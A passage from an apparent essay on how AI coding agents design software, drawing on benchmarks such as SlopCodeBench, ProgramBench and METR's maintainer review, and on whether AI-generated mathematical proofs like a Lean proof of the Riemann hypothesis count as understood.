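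Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary code and language models in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*. Refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does. In their benchmark, MiniCode, an agent receives several independent solutions and must reduce them to one shared library and a set of shorter programs that use it. The team, which included Ellis, measured how much the code shrank and whether it still worked.

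Librarian, the researchers' own method, samples several possible libraries, ranks them and keeps the best. It achieved compression rates 1.6 to 2 times better than leading coding agents, and its programs were also correct more often. The comparison dates from June 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

Compression can still reward a bad design. Suppose a shop charges 20% sales tax and gives members a 20% discount. Both calculations contain `price * 0.2`, so a system that looks only at the text might move them into one function called `fifth`. If the code uses this function often enough, the total code gets shorter. But if the tax rises to 22%, changing `fifth` would also change the discount. Parnas would have put the tax and the discount in separate modules because they can change separately. Recognizing this requires knowing why each rate is 20%, which repeated text doesn't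 reveal.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Most coding benchmarks don't test design, because their tasks are single bug fixes or features within a structure that people have already chosen. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) leaves the whole structure to the agent, which receives a working program and its documentation and must design and write a new codebase that behaves the same way.

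Other agents had fuzzed the original program, which means running it on many different inputs, and turned what they found into tests to check the result. These tests compare only the two programs' behaviour, so either of Parnas's designs for the index of shifted lines would pass.

Yang and colleagues found that models favoured monolithic, single-file programs that differed sharply from the code people had written. A single-file program isn't necessarily poorly designed, because one file can contain several modules in Parnas's sense. But programmers usually split a large program into files, partly to make module boundaries visible and partly to let several people work on it at once.

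The agents also had little reason to make the program easy to change, because they only had to reproduce its behaviour once. In the cost-of-change measure, the expected number of each future change was zero, so extra work on flexibility would have been wasted. ProgramBench is therefore good evidence of how agents organise code when nobody asks them for a particular structure, but weaker evidence of what they could do for a program that people planned to maintain for ten years.

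### Code that has to grow

Extending a program shows whether its design was good. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents by making them extend their own code. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and has to implement them in the program it has written so far. The requirements force the agent to make architectural decisions, but they don't prescribe the program's internal structure.

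Suppose an agent writes the newsletter program and at first has to send only emails. At the next checkpoint, some subscribers want text messages. The quickest change is another branch:

```
def send(person, text):
    if person.channel == "email":
        email(person.address, text)
    elif person.channel == "sms":
        sms(person.phone, text[:160])
```

Billing and unsubscribing soon need similar branches, because text messages cost money and people cancel them differently. Adding a third channel then means finding and changing every such place. An agent could instead give each channel its own module, with functions for sending, billing and cancelling, and reduce `send` to one line:

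```
def send(person, text):
    CHANNELS[person.channel].send(person, text)
```

Adding a channel then takes one new module and one new entry in the `CHANNELS` table. This version turns the idea of a channel, which was implicit in the scattered branches, into an explicit concept that the rest of the program can use. Both versions pass the same tests.

*SlopCodeBench* measures two kinds of decline. Structural erosion means that complexity collects in a few places, as it would in `send` if every request added another branch. Verbosity means redundant code. Across 15 agents, erosion rose during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. No agent solved any problem from start to finish, and the best one passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. These scores are from March 2026, and newer models have probably improved on them.

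The agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects, and twice as eroded. The human projects declined less often over their histories, and by smaller amounts. The comparison somewhat favors people, because programmers tend to publish and maintain the projects they are proudest of, and several people may have reviewed each change, while the agents worked on set problems without a reviewer. Still, these advantages don't explain why the agents' code got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

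### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Metrics such as verbosity are only a substitute for the opinion of the people who maintain a program. METR asked some maintainers about changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects in which tests check whether each change works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

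METR had four active maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by AI. It also included human changes already known to be good, because maintainers disagree with one another and sometimes reject good work. It then divided the acceptance rate for the AI changes by the rate for the human ones. If maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI changes that passed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's scores. With that gap, an agent that the grader scored at 50% would have an acceptance rate of about 26%.

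The result is only partly about design. Some maintainers objected to the quality of the code, but The Decoder notes that many rejections were for functional errors, where the change passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying problem. Other changes broke unrelated parts of the program. Better tests would have caught some of these mistakes, but tests of behaviour can't detect a design flaw such as a badly placed module.

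METR does not treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Human contributors normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, but the agents had no chance to. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so maintainers may reject a quite different share today. The study is better evidence that the tests are unreliable than it is of how a current agent would respond to a reviewer who asked for a cleaner design.

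### A C compiler by sixteen agents

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. According to gu-log's *Swift Creator Chris Lattner Reviews Claude's C Compiler* (2026), sixteen copies worked in parallel, and the result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of Rust code and cost about $20,000 in model output.

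Carlini specified more than the finished behaviour. He asked for a compiler that needed no other software libraries, worked as a substitute for the standard compiler GCC, and could support several kinds of processor. He also asked for an intermediate form between C and the processor's instructions, in which every variable receives a value only once. The two C statements on the left would become the two on the right:

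```
x = 1;            x1 = 1
x = x + 2;        x2 = x1 + 2
```

It is now clear which value of x each line refers to, so a program can simplify the code more easily. An intermediate form also separates the language from the machine. If a compiler has ten ways to speed up code and supports three processors, programmers working directly on each processor's instructions might have to write 30 routines. With a shared form, they write ten, plus a translator for each processor. The intermediate form is one of the most useful concepts in compiler design, and people both came up with it and decided to use it.

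The agents decided how to carry it out. They divided the work, usually by taking the most obvious unfinished problem, and wrote the parts that read C, improve the intermediate code and produce instructions. Carlini supplied tests throughout. He also gave some agents design jobs. One merged duplicate code, because models often rewrite functions that already exist. Another criticised the structure as an experienced Rust programmer might, then reorganised it.

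In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, the C compiler Clang and the language Swift, called the compiler a milestone. He was impressed that an AI system could keep many subsystems consistent and preserve the architecture while it corrected errors. He compared the compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, but he thought several design choices were aimed more at passing tests than at building general abstractions.

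According to Willison's summary of the review, Lattner concludes that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the writing of code. Lattner also expects AI to routinely rewrite and translate existing programs. This is consistent with Google's experience, where agents and developers completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. In such jobs, the old program shows what the new one should do.

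The compiler therefore shows that agents can, with people's help, keep to a familiar architecture over a large body of code. It gives little reason to think that they can invent one, because C has a detailed written standard, GCC could provide correct answers for comparison, and compiler textbooks and open-source compilers already contained designs for the main modules. The agents had no internet access, but their training text very probably included several such compilers. The programs that the agents' compiler produced ran slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations switched off, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones.

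*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by Ajeya Cotra of METR, groups the compiler with a web browser and a large game that agents ported to a new platform. One person working alone would have needed weeks or months for each. Cotra describes all three projects as very well-specified, and agents did better on them than their measured time horizons suggested.

By autumn, agents were producing much larger codebases, such as the 17 million lines of Lean in the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Luke Sernau's much shorter version showed that the original was enormously wasteful as software. Sernau and Claude could safely cut so much because Lean could check that the new version still proved the same theorem. Compilers have no equally complete check, and they also have to change to support new processors and language features.

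### Ability, rewards, context or instructions

Coding agents may divide programs badly because they can't do better, because training never rewarded good design, because they lack information about users and their future needs, or because nobody asked them for good design. A company that wants better programs has to know which of these is the cause, because retraining a model costs much more than writing a longer prompt.

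*SlopCodeBench* tested the effect of explicitly telling agents to write good code. The instructions reduced initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, but the code then declined at the same rate as without them. Suppose a program starts with a verbosity score of 30 and gains 4 at each later checkpoint. With the instructions, it would start at 20 and still gain 4 each time, so after three more checkpoints it would score 32, which is worse than the 30 it would have started with otherwise.

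Some of the clutter was there because nobody had asked the agents to avoid it. But the decline continued even when they were asked, so missing instructions can't be the only cause. More specific instructions might work better. "Write clean code" doesn't specify that an agent should reorganise its modules before adding the next feature, as Carlini's design agent did for the compiler.

Missing information about users can't be the whole explanation either. In *ProgramBench* the agent can answer any question about the program's behaviour by running the original, and it still tends to put everything in one file. The agent doesn't know which parts people will want to change. Human programmers often don't know this either when they start, but they may have watched customers use similar programs for years. An agent that had seen the shop's tax rate change twice would have a reason to keep the tax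 rate separate from the discount.

Rewards for correct answers fit the pattern in *SlopCodeBench* well, since they give no credit for code that will be easy to extend. Developers could train agents on sequences of requests instead, with a total reward of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

where rᵢ is 1 if the program passes the tests after request i and 0 if it doesn't. An agent trained on separate tasks loses nothing by leaving a mess after the first request. With this total, a mess that makes the later requests harder would cost it reward. The training would be expensive, because each attempt involves many stages, and it might be hard to tell which early decision caused a failure at the end.

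To find out whether rewards cause the poor designs, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on separate tasks and one on sequences of tasks, and compare their designs on new problems. The studies so far compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once, so researchers can't tell from them whether a model designs badly because nobody rewarded good design or because it couldn't learn it.

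Some evidence suggests that coding agents can design better software than they usually do. Librarian can only choose among libraries that a model has written, so its lead over coding agents suggests that they do worse partly because they stop at the first design that works. Sernau's short version of the Riemann proof also shows that Claude can help remove an enormous amount of repetition when someone sets out to do so.

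However, both of these started from finished work. Librarian had access to all the programs that would use its library, and Sernau had a complete proof to shorten. The agent that wrote the first version of `send` had only one channel to work from, and it had to decide whether a second was likely enough to justify a separate module. Predicting future needs like this is harder, and people often get it wrong too, as Parnas did with his shifter module.

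A simple experiment based on Parnas's method could test whether agents lack foresight or design skill. Before the first checkpoint, researchers could give some agents a list of the decisions most likely to change, such as the number of channels, and give others an equally long list of decisions that will stay the same. They could then count how many modules each group has to alter later. If the agents told about likely changes altered far fewer modules, they already knew how to hide a decision inside a module and had lacked only the forecast. If both groups altered the same number, more information about users would be unlikely to help, and developers would have to change the training.

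## What is missing when a correct proof cannot be understood

Naur thought that the main thing programmers produce is their understanding of a program's design, which is lost when they all leave, even if the program keeps running. Many mathematicians take a similar view of proofs. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics, rather than by a quota of definitions, theorems and proofs. By this measure, a correct proof that nobody can follow has achieved little so far, even if the theorem is famous.

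A small example shows what understanding can add. One line of algebra proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n². So does a picture in which an L-shaped border of 3 dots turns a single dot into a 2 by 2 square, a border of 5 turns that into a 3 by 3 square, and so on. The picture also shows why the totals are squares, and it suggests asking whether cubes can be built in layers too. They can, with layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 small blocks, so the running totals of those numbers must be cubes.

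### The right proof and the first proof

Part of Terence Tao's lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 started from Thurston's essay. In the published version, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) assumes that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics and asks what mathematicians want from it. He begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible but has to keep adding to it. Somebody must also verify that the solutions are correct and explain them well enough for people to follow. Other mathematicians then have to digest them and use them in their own work.

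Tao calls the last stage canonicalization. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results, give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", and teach it from textbooks. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. One of his reasons, reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, is that engineers and physicists look for mathematics in textbooks rather than in the latest research papers.

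For most of history, people who solved a hard problem usually had to understand it, so counting solutions was a fair way to measure understanding. Tao expects AI to weaken the connection between solving problems and understanding them, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Good prose doesn't guarantee understanding either. Tao points out that human authors leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. As a young mathematician, he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers in frustration and came to understand how Bourgain thought. Models often put the emphasis in the wrong place. Claude's written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem opened with the observation that a number other than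 1/2 is either more or less than 1/2. Boldt suggests that models explain routine steps at length because those steps recur in their training text, while new ones don't.

Tao would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" like the credit people used to get for new proofs. This would be a large change from the situation Thurston described, according to McBurnett, in which exposition and teaching were "non-credit-producing".

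*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that Tao's stages begin only once there is a claim to prove. Its example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could become a mathematical object. Tao would probably accept the point, since he limits his analysis to problem solving and says that theory building needs a separate one. Explaining a proof may uncover the concept behind it, but some concepts come from people who were not trying to explain a proof, so digestion can't supply everything a solver leaves out.

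### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Tao. They hold that a proof has to be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. They argue that proof is a special reason for belief because a reader can in principle check it without taking anybody's word for it. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but people trust them partly because a formal version could fill in every step. A formal proof that arrives without an intelligible one leaves out the argument it was supposed to guarantee.

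Kevin Buzzard pointed to the same gap when he said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He said this within days of the announcement and began with "At the minute", so he was describing a temporary state.

The checked proof is very strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so one could reply that the question is settled and understanding can follow. Rubinstein and others confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and ran an independently written checker over the nearly 1.5 million declarations involved. Six checkers later accepted the shortened version. Using several is sensible because models have found bugs in proof checkers that let false proofs through, as Boldt notes.

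People can also use the result without understanding the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to work only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Later work showed that, under the hypothesis, a number n is prime if it passes the test for every base up to 2(log n)². For a 100-digit number, that is about 106,000 bases. Alpöge and Claude's proof removes that condition, and users of the test do not need to know what a theta lift is.

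A readable argument can still be wrong. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the hypothesis, written without AI, was also circulating on the day of Alpöge's announcement. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents formalised it in Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis.

De Toffoli and Duede's point about one person checking a proof also depends on the proof's length. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading the original 17 million lines would take about 16 years. The compact version would take less than a month, although its lines are probably harder to read. But a reader who checked every line might still not know why the theorem is true, so being able to check a proof and gaining insight from it are separate requirements. It seems better to call the Lean code a proof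 and say that it lacks an explanation, since not calling it one wouldn't make the theorem less certain.

*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two models of progress that help explain the remaining disagreement. On the "checklist" model, progress is mainly settling problems that people have declared important, so the Riemann hypothesis is now settled. On the "generative encounter" model, progress is open-ended and depends on human purposes and experience. Someone who prefers the second model can accept that the proof is correct and still think that most of the work remains to be done.

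### An unreadable proof, imagined and real

More than a year before the real proof, Asvin G. (2025), in *The Second Machine Turn*, imagined an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 pages that no human could follow. He expected each step to be simple and the ideas to be familiar ones from number theory, but connected in ways that nobody could trace.

His reason was that people and machines have different limits. People have small working memories, so they build up a large stock of concepts that keep each mental step easy. Machines can manage with fewer concepts and far more calculation. He expressed this by splitting the complexity of a body of mathematics Z into three parts:

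K(Z) = K(W) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)

Here K is the length of the shortest description, W is the stock of concepts, and f maps those concepts to the mathematics they describe. People supposedly keep K(f) small by enlarging W, while machines do the opposite. The formula doesn't express this well, because K ignores running time, but the damaged chessboard fits the informal argument.

The real proof was at first even less readable than the imagined one, since its written version was more than 25 times as long. It also relied on established theory, as Asvin G. had predicted. But he had imagined an AI working alone, whereas a person helped choose the direction of this proof and could describe its central idea on the first day. Within roughly two weeks, Liu also had a much shorter written version. It was about 700 pages, which is long but not unusual for human mathematics, since the classification of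 finite simple groups filled tens of thousands of journal pages.

Asvin G. described three possible futures. People might develop "conceptual interfaces" that turn machine proofs into ideas they can grasp. Mathematics might split into a human branch that values insight and a machine branch that accepts any verified result. Or, most likely in his view, mathematicians might turn from proofs to other work, such as choosing questions and building frameworks. The two weeks after the Riemann proof looked most like the first future, because people immediately started writing guides. But a theorem that famous was bound to attract guides, and the hundreds of less famous results that OpenAI released in October may not.

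### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is almost the reverse of the Riemann proof. It fits on three lines and anyone can check it, but the formulas don't show how they were found. Tao's account on What's new begins with how unlikely they look. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have 360 in total. For the Jacobian determinant to be constant, about 1,300 of its coefficients must vanish.

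The explanation starts with multiplication. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. The cubic alone therefore does not determine which pair was multiplied, so the multiplication cannot be undone globally. But it can be undone locally. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly from 1, 2 and 3, and someone who knew which root belonged to the linear factor can still identify it. A counterexample to the conjecture needs a map that, like this one, can be undone locally but not globally.

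There are still too many variables. Write the linear polynomial as az + bw and the quadratic one as cz² + dzw + ew². Doubling the first and halving the second leaves the product unchanged, so Tao adds the condition

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

This fixes the scale and also prevents the two polynomials from sharing a root. Then he considers only products in which the coefficient of z²w is 1, which means that

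ad + bc = 1

Five numbers with two conditions leave three degrees of freedom, and the product also has three coefficients left. The last step is to describe every permitted pair by three unrestricted numbers, using only polynomial formulas in both directions. This turns out to be possible, and the resulting map is Alpöge's up to trivial changes of variable. The three points that his map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0) correspond to the three choices of linear factor in

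w(z − w/2)(z + w/2)

Tao removes some of the surprises, but not all of them. He calls the last step a "miracle" and admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of it. But unlike the formulas, his account gives readers a reason to expect three points to collide and an idea they can try with other polynomials. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains less. It shows that some simple properties determine which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but leaves the coefficients as an open problem.

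The simplifying idea predates Tao's account, which he describes as an exercise in digesting an existing geometric explanation. He used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. The earliest geometric description attributed to a named person came from Andy Jiang, who also used AI. A model may therefore have helped supply the explanation as well as the counterexample, though it isn't clear how much of the geometric idea came from the model.

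### Shorter proofs and better explanations

Re-proving a result is a stronger test of understanding than checking it, because a mathematician has to rebuild the argument. Outside researchers have re-proved OpenAI's faster method of multiplying matrices. This shows that other people can reconstruct the argument, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone found a simpler idea, because a new proof could follow the original closely.

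Several groups have been shortening and explaining the Riemann proof at the same time. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic shortened the code with Claude. Rubinstein directed models from three companies in writing a guide, whose second version works through the simplest case in full, and later produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola had Claude draft, which identifies exactly which steps it assumes without proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, treats the hard arithmetic estimate as an assumption and records that Lean has checked the proof of the hypothesis from this assumption. Readers can therefore see that most of what they don't understand is in the proof of that estimate.

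These efforts make the proof easier to read, but most keep its ideas. Holtz changed part of the argument. The original proof controls a sum over primes at every point of very long intervals. Holtz needs only an average of a similar sum at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256, ...), which are enough to reveal any zero to the right of the line. Holtz also restates the missing arithmetic estimate in a form that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Such independence is often a sign that a definition is closer to the right one, because it removes choices irrelevant to the result.

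Building on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein, Holtz supplied an idea that simplifies the analytic half. Nobody has yet done the same for the arithmetic half, so Buzzard's remark now applies mainly to that half. Alpöge expects better concepts to make the difficulty disappear. According to McBurnett, he thinks that when something is really hard, mathematicians have so far set it up badly.

Models have clearly helped people digest proofs, mostly by drafting, shortening and checking under someone's direction, and they might eventually do more of this alone. McBurnett reports that Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch imagine agents that distil a vast library of machine-made mathematics for people, with mathematicians as interpreters. To test this, someone could give an agent the Lean code for the arithmetic half, ask for a short explanation, and see whether number theorists can use it to prove something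 new.

### Who needs the concepts

The claim that mathematics needs concepts can mean that people need them to understand results, that people need them to make further progress, or that machines need them. The evidence for each is quite different.

The first claim is the best supported. Many people could verify the Jacobian map within hours, but doing so didn't help them understand why it worked until somebody described the geometry. The same is true of the millions of lines that no one has read. Better AI wouldn't change this, because human memory and attention are the limit.

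There is also good evidence that concepts help people make further progress. Gao found new counterexamples from the geometric description of the Jacobian map, and the use of growing number fields spread to questions about polynomials and waves after mathematicians had explained and simplified the unit distance proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* gives another of Tao's reasons to expect this. People who work out a proof slowly also gain expertise, notice new directions and record instructive dead ends, and they can miss all of this when an AI produces the proof efficiently.

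People can still make some progress without this understanding. Miller's test immediately became certain, and one mathematician turned the Jacobian map into a counterexample to a related conjecture by altering it slightly. AxiomMath extended the Riemann method to families of number systems within ten days, although McBurnett notes that its result depended on three published theorems. These uses stay close to the original results. More distant uses have come after explanations, but the explanations may not be the only reason, because mathematicians may choose to explain the results that already look most promising.

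The claim about machines is the least certain. Tao argues that models do well at mathematics partly because people spent centuries building canonical definitions and theories. He calls the models' training data "quite literally, the output of the canonicalization process". This is a convincing account of how current models learned, but it doesn't show that later models will need new textbooks, since AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess without training on human games.

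*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results that human and AI proofs rely on, and finds that AI proofs are nearly twice as similar to one another as they are to human ones. Models tend to build an argument from foundational tools where people would cite a later, more established result, and this difference is more likely when the proof is complex. Models may therefore depend less than people do on a theory's more advanced concepts. But the foundational tools are also products of canonicalization, and models may rely on them only because they appear so often in training text.

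Machines probably need concepts of some kind. The exponential bounds for resolution apply to any solver, and Asvin G. adds that explicit concepts make proofs easier to repair. When Andrew Wiles found a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, he could tell which component had failed and replace it without starting again. An agent could do the same with named lemmas. Neither argument requires those lemmas to make sense to people, so machines could in principle develop mathematical concepts that only they use.

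If people stopped doing canonical work, models would still have everything already in the textbooks, so they would not suddenly get worse. Problems would probably appear first in new areas, where each proof would need the same pieces rebuilt from older material. Boldt reported in August that people still did almost all the work of turning raw formal proofs into reusable parts of Lean's library. Sernau's shortened proof suggests that Claude can do some of this work, but shorter code isn't necessarily reusable.

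Researchers could measure how much digestion helps machines by asking identical agents to extend the Riemann method to new zeta functions with a fixed amount of computation. One group would get the original code, another the compact version, and a third the compact version with a good human explanation. If the third group did no better than the second, it would be hard to argue that machines need explanations written for people, at least for problems so close to the original.
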